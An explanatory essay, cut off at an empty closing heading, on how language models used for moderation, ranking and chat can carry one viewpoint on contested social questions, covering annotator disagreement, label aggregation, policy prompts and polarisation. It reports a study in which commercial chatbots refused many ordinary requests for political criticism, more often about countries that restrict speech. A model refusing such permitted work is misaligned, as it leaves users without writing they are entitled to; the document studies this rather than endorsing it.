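# Bias and Polarisation Risks When Language Models Adopt a Single Perspective on Contested Social Questions

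## How one viewpoint gets into a language model's decisions

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Companies use such models to decide which posts break their rules, to order the posts in a feed and to answer questions about politics. Much of this work touches contested questions, on which informed people disagree because of their values, identity or experience. The model still has to produce an output, which may be closer to one group's view than to another's. Over millions of posts, the system could treat some groups' speech unfairly and change how divided people are.

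In a 2024 Facebook video, a woman films herself confronting a transgender woman in the women's bathroom of an American university. The caption calls the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and questions why anyone should tolerate this. Nine users reported the video, Meta left it up, and one of the nine appealed to the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), the Board's members disagreed about how to interpret the post. The majority considered it an offensive contribution to a public debate and upheld Meta's decision. A minority considered it a deliberate attack on a particular person and on transgender people as a group, serious enough to create an imminent risk of discrimination or violence.

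A language model may have to classify a post like this one by deciding whether it breaks a rule, rank it, or discuss it with a user. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would hand more of the classifying to advanced AI systems, which Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes as tools built on large language models. By June such models had taken over half of all human review requests, according to a Financial Times account in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta expects AI to apply human judgement "more consistently". In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw promise in the plan but worried about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay". Dupré's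 *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that some Meta staff have since complained that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave alone. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans. That figure is hard to interpret for the bathroom video, because counting mistakes requires a correct answer and the Board could not agree on one.

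Ranking determines how many people see a post that stays up. The social network X uses a ranking model called Grok to help fill its "For You" feed. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argues that the model learned which content holds attention from likes, replies and reposts, so its preferences no longer appear in the code X publishes. If he is right, the most active users in effect supply the model's training labels.

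Discussion includes both what a chatbot writes when someone asks about the video and what it refuses to write. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about countries that permit it, although the researchers sent every request from an Australian address.

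### Annotators and their labels

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, so a viewpoint can enter through the annotators, the people (or models standing in for them) who label texts used to train or test a system. Several annotators usually label each text, and they often disagree. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) gives disagreement rates for four collections of texts: 46% for abuse in conversations with chatbots, 66% for irony, 69% for hate speech on the network Gab and 73% for the stance of news articles on controversial topics. The paper does not make clear what these percentages count. With only two labels, no more than half of the votes can go against the majority, so a figure like 69% makes sense only as the share of texts on which at least one annotator disagreed with the others.

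The developer then has to decide how to use the divided votes. A majority vote keeps only the label that most annotators of a text chose. This single category, called a hard label, then counts as the correct answer. A soft label gives each category a probability, usually its share of the votes, so three votes against one become 75% and 25%. Muscato and colleagues instead use the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into probabilities; applied to counts of three and one, it gives 88% and 12%. Some developers now train models directly on soft labels. Disaggregated labels keep each annotator's choice separate. A developer can always compute a hard or a soft label from them, but nobody can recover the individual votes from a hard label.

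Some invented numbers show how much can disappear. Suppose that 80% of a pool of annotators belong to group A and 20% to group B, and that 10% of A and 90% of B find a certain kind of post hateful. The share of the whole pool that calls it hateful is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 8% + 18% = 26%.

The majority label is therefore "not hateful". It matches 90% of A's judgements but only 10% of B's. A developer who checks it against all the individual judgements together will see a respectable-looking 74% match.

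Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes this worse. If three randomly drawn people label each post, a majority will call a post of this kind hateful about 17% of the time. With five people the figure falls to 11%, and with a very large panel it approaches zero. Larger panels are usually used to correct careless labelling, but here they remove more of B's view. The majority label flips only when B supplies more than half of the pool, so it depends on whom the project recruits.

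A soft label of 26% at least shows that annotators disagreed. But it would also be 26% if about a quarter of each of the two groups found the post hateful. To tell whether the groups differ, a developer needs each annotator's label and some record of who the annotators were. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that few public datasets include that record.

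### Why annotators disagree

The example assumes that B's members hold a settled view, but in real data a dissenting vote may have other causes. Xu and Jurgens sort the sources of disagreement into data factors (poor or ambiguous text, missing context), task factors (vague instructions, choice of scale, screen design) and annotator factors (individual traits, group membership, inconsistency). Across all three, they separate systematic variation, which a model can learn because it recurs, from random variation, which it cannot learn. For contested questions, it matters most whether a disagreement comes from careless error, ambiguous text or systematic differences between people.

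Annotators often make errors. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency comes from people wavering over hard cases rather than from carelessness. Still, it is roughly as large as the dissent in the example above, so a 26% vote share is weak evidence of stable disagreement until someone checks whether the same people dissent again.

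Ambiguity comes from the text or the instructions. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, a hostile word that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves. Whether a post containing one is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the annotator may have no way to know. More context can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but not a disagreement between people who have all the context and weigh it differently.

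That last kind of difference is real but varies by task. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with how they judge toxicity, including in African American English, and that community insiders label gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Moral values seem to affect judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. On less socially charged tasks, such as rating word similarity, demographic traits do not consistently explain the labels. Even where groups differ on average, a person's group does not determine their judgement; in the example, one in ten members of B sides with most of A.

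Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed the cases where their answers differed. Before the review, they had given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases in which they accepted each other's answers as equally right, agreement reached at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, usually because annotators interpreted the comment differently. These findings support both the view that much annotator disagreement is not real and the view that disagreement can reflect more than error.

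The remedy for an annotation problem depends on its cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or filtering annotators who ignore instructions, and treats ambiguity and subjectivity as separate problems. It also lists identity as a separate problem, which arises when the annotators do not match the population whose judgement the developer wanted. On a contested question, the choice of that population is also contested. Real cases do not always fit a single category. Meta defended its ruling on the bathroom video partly by calling the post ambiguous, since it could be read as questioning one woman's presence or the general policy on bathrooms, but the Board's minority found the post's intent clear.

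### Policies, preferences and default prompts

A platform that uses a language model can skip much of the labelling and put its written policy in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the post. The policy's wording can then bring a viewpoint into the model's decisions. Before January 2025, Meta banned "statements denying existence" of a protected group, and its public rules allowed gender-based exclusion only from health and support groups. That month it deleted the ban and extended the exemption to spaces such as restrooms and sports leagues. A majority of the Board found that the video broke neither version of the rules, so the outcome stayed the same, but a minority found that it broke the old version. The Board also objected to the word "transgenderism" in the revised policy because Meta must frame its rules neutrally. A model given that policy receives the word as part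 of its input, even if a human moderator might skim past it.

Even the style of a policy affects a model's decisions. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), accuracy was around five points higher with an annotator-friendly version of the hate speech policy than with other versions. Larger models were less sensitive to such rewording but still affected by it.

A policy only partly displaces a model's own standard, so whoever writes the policy does not fully control the decisions. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, first asked two models to remove or allow 500 posts with no policy, which showed their default standard. They then supplied a permissive policy that banned only explicit dehumanisation. Llama-3.1-8B had removed 373 posts by default and still removed 49% of them; for Mistral-7B the share was 27%. These figures overstate the resistance, because the 373 posts must include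 some that the permissive policy also bans. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found something similar with 300 posts containing slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. None of the AI systems they audited reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and adding explicit definitions of reclaimed use to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

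Some of that standard comes from training on human preferences. In the common form of this method, people compare two answers to the same question, and the developer fits a scoring model to their choices. Under the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer *x* to answer *y* is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))),

where r is the score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Take the pool from the example and assume that everyone prefers the answer that matches their own judgement. Then 74% choose "not hateful", and the best-fitting scores place that answer ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05 points ahead, for every user. Each answer has a single score, so B's opposite preference survives only as a narrower margin. This is arithmetic about a simplified method, and the size of the effect in any current product is a separate matter.

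The default prompt takes effect after training and is easier to change. It is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. xAI, which develops the Grok assistant, publishes its prompts. Other companies may keep theirs confidential, so Barreto and colleagues tested only models they could run themselves. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a viewpoint comes from training or from the prompt. The Oversight Board lists training data, reinforcement learning, system-level instructions and automatic guardrails among the places where developers shape answers, but it could not determine which of them had produced the refusals it measured.

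### Two meanings of bias

People who call such a system biased may mean that it makes more mistakes about one group than about another. A common measure is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the system flags, computed separately for each group. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) scores hate speech classifiers in part by a rate of this kind. Computing it requires a list of posts that really are harmless, and on contested questions that list often comes from a majority vote. In the example, a model that always returned "not hateful" would make no errors against the majority label but would contradict 90% of the judgements of B's members. The flag rate, the share of a group's posts that a system labels harmful, rightly or wrongly, doesn't require correct labels, but without them it cannot show that a difference between groups is unfair.

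Others use "bias" to mean political lean, a measured tendency of a model's outputs to fall closer to one side. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) use it this way in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, where they define communication bias as the "systematic favoring of certain social, cultural, or political perspectives" in what models generate. They add that most existing models appear liberal, though not on every issue. A model can have either fault without the other. It may misread a dialect yet show no detectable political lean, or lean clearly in conversation yet flag both sides' posts at the same rate.

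### Polarisation, and a puzzle

Ideological polarisation means that groups' positions on issues are far apart, or that fewer people hold positions in the middle. Researchers usually place survey answers on a scale and compare the groups' averages, or count how many people remain near the centre. These two measures can give different results, because a group that splits towards both ends of the scale may keep the same average. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust between political camps. Surveys often ask people to rate each camp from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm); someone who gives 80 to their own side and 20 to the other has a gap of 60. Homogenisation means that opinions become more alike, so survey answers spread less widely or texts grow more similar.

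Kuenzler and Schmid argue that language models may intensify polarisation. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, by the European civic freedoms organisation ECNL, warns of "ideological homogeneity" because many platforms build on the same few models and inherit the choices made in training them. Both concerns start from models that favour certain views, but the first is about growing division and the second is about uniformity.

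Opinions become more homogeneous if everyone who uses a model moves the same fraction *k* of the way towards its position *m*. A person at *x* ends up at *x* + *k*(*m* − *x*), and the distance between any two groups shrinks from *d* to (1 − *k*)*d*, wherever *m* lies. With groups at 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale, a model at 3 and *k* = 0.1, the groups move to 2.1 and 7.5. The gap narrows from 6 to 5.4, even though the model's position is much closer to the first group's.

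A single viewpoint can drive people apart only if something else also happens. The group that the model disfavours might recoil from it or move to a rival model. People might resent having their posts removed, which would raise affective polarisation even while positions on issues converged. Kuenzler and Schmid propose a different mechanism, in which answers follow each user's preferences and so create echo chambers. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answers to what it infers the user wants to hear, and it involves many viewpoints rather than one. They argue for the effect but do not measure it.

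People also disagree about what the systems should do instead. Some want one standard for everyone, so that the bathroom video gets the same ruling no matter who posted it or who complains. Perspectivists treat systematic disagreement among annotators as information to keep and model. They favour perspective-aware models, which predict how different people or groups would judge the video, or how their judgements would divide. A third group, concerned mainly with chatbots, wants neutral answers that treat opposing positions with equal care and do not take a side. This is easier in conversation than in moderation, where the video either stays up or comes down.

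## The case for one standard applied to everyone

A platform that hosts the bathroom video has to decide whether to keep or remove it, even if it adds a warning or lets users filter their own feeds. Knowing that 26% of annotators find a post hateful doesn't settle that decision. Someone has to choose the percentage at which the platform removes posts, and that cutoff applies to everyone. People who favour a single standard would rather the platform choose it openly, in words, than arrive at one through a vote.

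They also want like cases treated alike, and small panels are bad at this. In the earlier example, a panel of three randomly drawn annotators calls a certain kind of post hateful about 17% of the time. Two users who upload identical copies to be judged by separate panels will therefore get opposite rulings about 28% of the time (2 × 0.17 × 0.83). A rule the platform applies consistently gives both users the same ruling.

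Users need to know the rules before they post, and they need grounds to appeal moderation decisions afterwards. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* cites research by Vaccaro and colleagues showing that people who contest automated moderation need consistent explanations tied to specific rules. A user can dispute the claim that a post broke a particular rule much more easily than the claim that most annotators disliked it.

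Some judgements are mistaken or prejudiced. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. This disagreement is systematic, but few people would want a moderation system to preserve it. Averaging everyone's labels lets the prejudice influence the result, but a platform can rule it out with a written standard.

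### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive annotation, in which they report their own judgement. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Many projects don't choose between the two, so their annotators fill the gaps in vague instructions with personal opinion. The resulting labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one rule.

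Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts. They asked one group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Pairs of annotators in that group agreed 74% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.20. A second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Pairs in that group agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question with only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15, no better than that of the group giving personal opinions.

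Unlike a one-line definition, detailed guidelines can get people to apply a standard that is not their own. The experiment doesn't show that the guidelines were right, since twenty people faithfully applying a bad rule would agree just as well.

Disagreements between annotators are also easier to interpret when they apply a written rule. If their labels differ, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the developer can retrain the person or rewrite the text. When annotators give their own opinions, the developer can't easily tell an honest difference from a mistake. Members of group B from the earlier example would apply the rule even if they disliked it, and would take any objection to whoever wrote it. No rulebook covers every case, however, so annotators inevitably use their own judgement sometimes. This is true even of long guidelines, such as the 300-page version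 for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A classifier trained on labelled examples learns a policy only through the labels, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that instead take the policy in the prompt, reason about how it applies to a piece of content, and return a verdict. A developer can edit the policy and run the same model again. In the setup on Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page, each reply ends with VIOLATION or SAFE.

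In one test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under all of them. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger model's accuracy as 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, and that reasoning about every post on a platform takes a lot of time and computing power.

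*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools on harder policies. It paired each of 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with three policies of roughly 16 to 33 rules, and the tools had to identify exactly which rules the chatbot had broken. The easiest policies had independent rules. The next added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed rules of all these kinds using invented concepts that no model could have seen in training.

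| Exact set of broken rules found | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The scoring is strict, since a typical conversation broke about six rules and an answer that missed one counted as wrong. Newer models may do better. But the jump from 2.0% to 42.3% suggests that the smaller model understands individual rules fairly well and fails when it has to combine them. That matters because real policies have many exceptions. Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its wording, overlooking context that ruled it out.

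A platform may need only a decision to keep or remove a post. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on this decision using posts from the social network Bluesky, which they labelled themselves under Bluesky's policy. They judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts to be violations. Bluesky's own system had caught 12% of those, with no false alarms. Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught 67%, but 45% of the posts it flagged were acceptable by the researchers' labels. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed violations and false alarms, Gemini reached 0.60 and Bluesky 0.22. With so few violations in the sample, a handful of different decisions would change either score noticeably. Detail helped, as it did with the human annotators. Adding specific enforcement rules to the bare category names roughly halved the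 rate at which models flagged posts.

*LPG* (2026) reports that classifiers left to reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on the standard they learned in training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that many image classifiers recognise risky content but do not reliably follow a changed rule. Retraining does not always fix this. Barreto and colleagues gave their two small models a stricter hate speech policy. The models should then have reversed every earlier decision to allow a post that the new policy bans. With the prompt alone, Llama reversed 48% of these decisions and Mistral reversed 58%. After further training on 1,500 examples labelled under the new policy, the shares fell to 21% and 12%.

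More explicit rules may work better. The method in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* keeps the official policy unchanged and adds a short list of rules, which a second model writes by studying the classifier's mistakes on 240 to 480 labelled examples. The classifier checks exceptions before violations and names the rule behind each decision. On three datasets, this raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, by 4.2 to 11.1 points and cut false-positive rates for particular groups by up to 24.1 points. The people who label the examples still influence which exceptions the system learns.

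A platform can also build its standard from past decisions, as courts do. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes an editable library of decided cases. To decide a new case, the system retrieves similar ones and takes a vote of their labels. In the Bluesky test, the best method using past decisions had an F1 of 0.59, almost as good as the written policy, but cost about three times as much to run on the commercial models.

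### One hidden correct label

The idea of a single standard also has a statistical form, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979. In their model, as Xu and Jurgens explain, each text has one true label that nobody observes directly. Annotators try to give that label but sometimes fail, some more often than others. The task is to estimate the true labels and the annotators' error rates together.

Suppose that a post is equally likely to be hateful or not before anyone looks at it. Two annotators who are right 60% of the time call it hateful, and a third who is right 90% of the time says it is not. If the post is hateful, the first two are right and the third is wrong. If it is not hateful, the reverse holds. The probability of seeing these three votes is therefore

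hateful: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036

not hateful: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144

and the probability that the post is not hateful is 0.144 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 80%. The majority loses. Each vote in effect carries a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the annotator's accuracy. That comes to about 0.41 for each of the first two and 2.20 for the third, so it would take six annotators of 60% accuracy to outvote the one at 90%.

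In practice nobody knows the annotators' accuracies in advance. The usual procedure starts with the majority vote as a provisional label and measures how often each annotator matches it. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The full model also estimates each annotator's error rate separately for each true label, so it can account for someone who rarely misses hateful posts but flags many harmless ones.

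The earlier figure of 25% for how often annotators contradict themselves comes from *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked American crowdworkers to label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label the same texts again two weeks later. The 16 who finished gave the same answer 74.2% of the time overall and 74.4% when judging offensive language. Even the most consistent annotator reached only 81.5%, so a few careless people don't explain the result.

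Different annotators labelling offensive language agreed 68.3% of the time, not much less often than individual annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. If everyone held a settled view of each text but gave the wrong label 15% of the time, they would match their own earlier labels about 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and two people with identical views would match each other equally often. On this rough calculation, steady differences of opinion lower agreement by only about six points, and the rest of the disagreement is noise.

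The inconsistency that Abercrombie and colleagues found in annotators' own answers supports the single-standard view, but the sample was tiny and the researchers deliberately chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. People probably change their answers less often on ordinary posts. The researchers also hoped that self-consistency would help to separate ambiguous texts from subjective ones. When two experts sorted the texts this way, they often disagreed, and the categories they settled on did not explain which texts had produced inconsistent answers. The study shows that labels contain a lot of noise, but it offers no reliable way to tell which dissenting votes are noise.

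### When the minority is consistent

The Dawid and Skene model has a serious weakness on contested questions, where it can misclassify a consistent minority as poor annotators. Suppose half of the posts divide groups A and B, and the other half are ordinary posts that members of both groups label correctly 90% of the time. Because A supplies most of the votes, the procedure adopts A's reading of the divisive posts. A's members then appear 90% accurate on all posts. B's members appear 90% accurate on ordinary posts but 10% accurate on divisive ones, so their average is 50%, no better than chance.

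If the model estimates a single accuracy figure for each person, it gives zero weight to votes from anyone rated at 50%. B's members then have no influence even on ordinary posts, where they are as accurate as anyone else. Estimating separate error rates for each true label reduces the damage, because the model learns that B's members overuse "hateful" and mainly discounts their votes for that label. But "hateful" is also how B's members label the divisive posts, so the model still discounts their view there.

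In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, split 80 to 20 into two groups, labelling 500 texts. As the share of divisive texts rose, majority voting, the Dawid and Skene model and three related methods kept recovering the larger group's view but increasingly lost the smaller group's. Much of this follows from the design, because no single label can match two groups that disagree. The results on annotator competence are more informative. Estimates from a widely used successor to the Dawid and Skene model correlated at only 0.58 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.81 for a version that allowed each group its own correct label. The simulation favours that version, because the annotators behaved exactly as it assumes. Still, Ivey and colleagues warn that a project manager relying on the widely used model could mistake good annotators for bad ones.

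This objection is much weaker when annotators apply a detailed written rule. At least where the rule is clear, there is a correct answer, and an annotator who keeps departing from it is making errors by the project's own standard. The model suits prescriptive labels but causes problems when developers use it to treat differences of opinion as errors.

### A written policy also takes a side

A written rule shifts the dispute to its wording. Meta's old and new rules on calls to exclude transgender women from women's restrooms favour opposing views of gender, and consistent enforcement would not have made either version neutral. The argument about prejudice has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which judgements are prejudiced and which are legitimate dissent. Röttger and colleagues, who set out the advantages of prescriptive annotation, warn that guidelines can disregard minority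 beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing them. Even a rule that everyone accepts may produce more errors for one group than for another.

Defenders of a single standard can reply that a written policy at least lets people see which side it favours. The Oversight Board could object to the word "transgenderism" because it appeared in Meta's published policy. A majority vote leaves no text to criticise, and a table of estimated annotator error rates is hardly better. Röttger and colleagues make the same point about annotation guidelines, which let people "review, challenge and disagree with" the belief that the labels encode.

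The value of publishing a standard depends on how closely the system follows it. Chance and Chang note that some moderation tools turn a numerical score into a decision at a cutoff that outsiders can't see, even though the list of banned categories is public. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' rules, so Majumdar and colleagues had to use those of a company that supplies its automated labels. When two models with the same full policy disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different parts of it, so one might rely on the definition of rudeness and the other on an exception. The reasons a model gives may also be unreliable. OpenAI warns that its models' reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given, so a user could end up appealing against a rule that had little to do with the decision.

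Outsiders can test a system against a published policy. Majumdar and colleagues examined 1,000 unlabelled Bluesky posts that closely resembled posts the platform had labelled. They judged that about 35% of the unlabelled posts broke the platform's rules.

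## The case for perspective-aware models, and how they work

Perspectivists accept that a platform must eventually keep the bathroom video or take it down, but they object to discarding labellers' disagreement earlier, when a developer prepares the training data. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. Under weak perspectivism, a project gathers several people's labels, or has experts discuss each case, and then settles on one label per text. Under strong perspectivism, the project keeps all the labels through training and testing. Since even a majority vote can count as weak perspectivism, the dispute with defenders of a single standard is mainly about the strong version.

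The argument for perspective-aware models combines three claims: disagreement is informative, majority labels leave out minorities' views, and a model should show uncertainty where people disagree. Each rests on its own assumptions, so a reader could accept one without the others.

### Disagreement as information

When annotators disagree about how to label a text, the usual practice is to treat the minority labels as mistakes. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that more than one label can be reasonable. For example, someone asked whether everything is OK answers, "I'm just mad at my agent." Annotators could fairly read that as a yes or a no. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. This variation also occurs outside politics. Plank cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on whether one sentence follows from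 another, where at least 20% of the data showed plausible variation.

Basile and colleagues extend the claim to medicine. They cite a kappa of only 0.25 for agreement on the grading of ovarian cancer slides. Although a correct answer presumably exists for each slide, they argue that a doctor can still learn from disagreement that a case is hard.

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) trace part of the usual practice to an ambiguity in the word "bias". An annotator whose labels fall far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If only that annotator knows the community a post comes from, the average may reflect the other annotators' prejudice.

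Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, also argue that when different panels judge posts containing the same phrase, their majority labels may contradict each other even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. Defenders of a single standard see these contradictions as a reason to write a rule, while perspectivists see them as a reason to record who gave which label.

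The claim assumes that annotators usually give their best judgement, as Plank acknowledges, and that they would give the same answer again. The second assumption is doubtful, since the people Abercrombie and colleagues tested changed about a quarter of their answers within two weeks. Fleisig and colleagues recommend ways to catch careless work without penalising people for disagreeing with the majority, such as asking the same person the same question twice or setting qualification tasks. These checks help remove unreliable annotators, but Basile and colleagues list separating error from opinion as an open problem.

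Disagreement between annotators can also reflect their views on something other than the text. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people judged, for example, whether an outfit matched a description or broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that a rule had been broken than that the relevant features were present. Two annotators may therefore agree about what a post means but disagree about whether its author deserves a penalty, and their labels alone won't show this.

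### Majority labels and the people a post targets

Basile and colleagues also want to stop developers from passing off the majority group's opinion as "seemingly objective advice". The worry is greatest when the outvoted annotators belong to the group that a post attacks. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite research by Zeerak Waseem in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech. They add that people with first-hand knowledge of a community are scarce on general crowdwork platforms, so a majority vote will nearly always go against them. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young, and that majority labels agree most often with white annotators.

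A project can instead recruit equal numbers from each group. Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, describe a collection of tweets about Brexit that six people, three of them Muslim immigrants, labelled for hate speech. If the labels split along group lines, the vote is tied and there is no majority label to learn from. Random recruitment would rarely produce such a panel. In the earlier example, where group B makes up 20% of the pool, only about 10% of six-person panels would include three or more members of B.

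Keeping every label helps only if some came from the people concerned. Its value also depends on whether developers know which differences between people to look for. According to Fleisig and colleagues, one study found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation did little to predict hate speech labels. Another found that race helped but gender and education did not. People's use of social media, and whether they considered toxic content a problem, helped a great deal. A panel balanced by age and gender could therefore miss the differences that predict how people label content.

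A minority among the annotators may not be a disadvantaged group in society. If most of a pool considered the bathroom video hateful, the outvoted annotators would be those who thought it contributed fairly to a debate. Majority voting can also remove prejudiced labels, which strong perspectivism would keep along with all the others. Giving extra weight to the targets of a post requires a further judgement about whose experience counts. Fleisig and colleagues complain that perspectivist research often leaves this judgement, and the limits of acceptable disagreement, unstated. They also warn that collecting more labels from minority groups takes up their time and reduces their privacy, and may bring them little in return.

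### Showing uncertainty where people divide

If a moderation system returns only "not hateful", a reviewer can't tell whether many people would object. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues want the system to predict how divided people would be, so that it can decline to decide or send the post to a human. Basile and colleagues hope this would also discourage people from relying too heavily on the machine. Muscato and colleagues found that their perspective-aware models were less confident when classifying irony and the stance of news articles. They attribute this to the models giving different viewpoints equal importance, and they warn against judging such a model by its confidence alone.

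This claim assumes that the annotators divide in roughly the same way as the people the system will affect, and that someone will act on the result. A predicted split can also reflect either the model's own uncertainty or real disagreement among people. Suppose a model barely understands a post's dialect, and estimates a 60% chance that everyone would find the post hateful and a 40% chance that nobody would. Its best single prediction is 60/40, the same as for a post that it understands well and that divides people 60 to 40. A reviewer might want a dialect expert for the first post and a policy decision for the second.

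### What the models predict

The survey *Perspectivist Approaches to Natural Language Processing* defines perspectivism as both a theoretical framework and a family of methods. Vitsakis and colleagues divide the methods into those that estimate how much people would disagree about a text and those that predict each annotator's label.

| Method | Labels needed | Output for a new text |
|---|---|---|
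| Soft labels | Vote counts for each text, without annotators' identities | One estimate of how the whole pool would divide |
| One output layer per annotator | Many labels from each person, stored with an ID | A predicted label for every person in the training data |
| Annotator embeddings | Labels with IDs, though some people may supply only a few | A predicted label for each of those people |
| Generated adapters | Labels with IDs, as for embeddings | A predicted label for each of those people |
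| Prompting | None to run it, but human labels to check it | A percentage, or answers in the role of different people |

The first four methods usually build on an encoder, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. BERT-base, a common but old choice, produces 768 of them. An output layer converts the list into one score per category, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

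### Training on soft labels

A model learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a cost, or loss, added up over the training texts. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, use cross-entropy, a standard loss, but replace the single correct label with the soft label. If *q*(*c*) is the soft label's probability for category *c* and *p*(*c*) is the model's prediction, the loss for one text is

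−Σ *q*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*),

where the sum runs over all the categories. Take a post that 60% of annotators call hateful and 40% do not. A confident prediction of 95/5 costs

−(0.6 ln 0.95 + 0.4 ln 0.05) = 0.031 + 1.198 = 1.229,

while a prediction of 60/40 costs

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673.

Almost all of the 1.23 loss comes from the 40% of annotators whose label gets very little probability in the confident prediction. The lowest possible loss for a 60/40 split is 0.67.

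A hard label removes the 40% from the calculation. The loss becomes −ln *p*(hateful), which is 0.05 for the 95/5 prediction and 0.51 for the 60/40 one. Training on hard labels therefore rewards false confidence, because the prediction that accurately describes the annotators now has ten times the loss of the exaggerated one, and a 99/1 prediction would have a lower loss than either.

Larger panels hide more of the minority's view and also make the model's false confidence worse. If 60% of the pool would call each of many similar posts hateful, a model trained on majority labels from panels of three should assign "hateful" a probability of about 65%. With very large panels, that probability approaches 100%.

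Basile and colleagues mention an easier way to get a similar result by including each text in the training data once for every label it received. If three annotators chose "hateful" and two did not, the total loss over the five copies is −(3 ln *p* + 2 ln (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of "hateful". This is exactly five times the soft loss, so the only difference is that texts with more labels count for more.

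### From votes to soft labels

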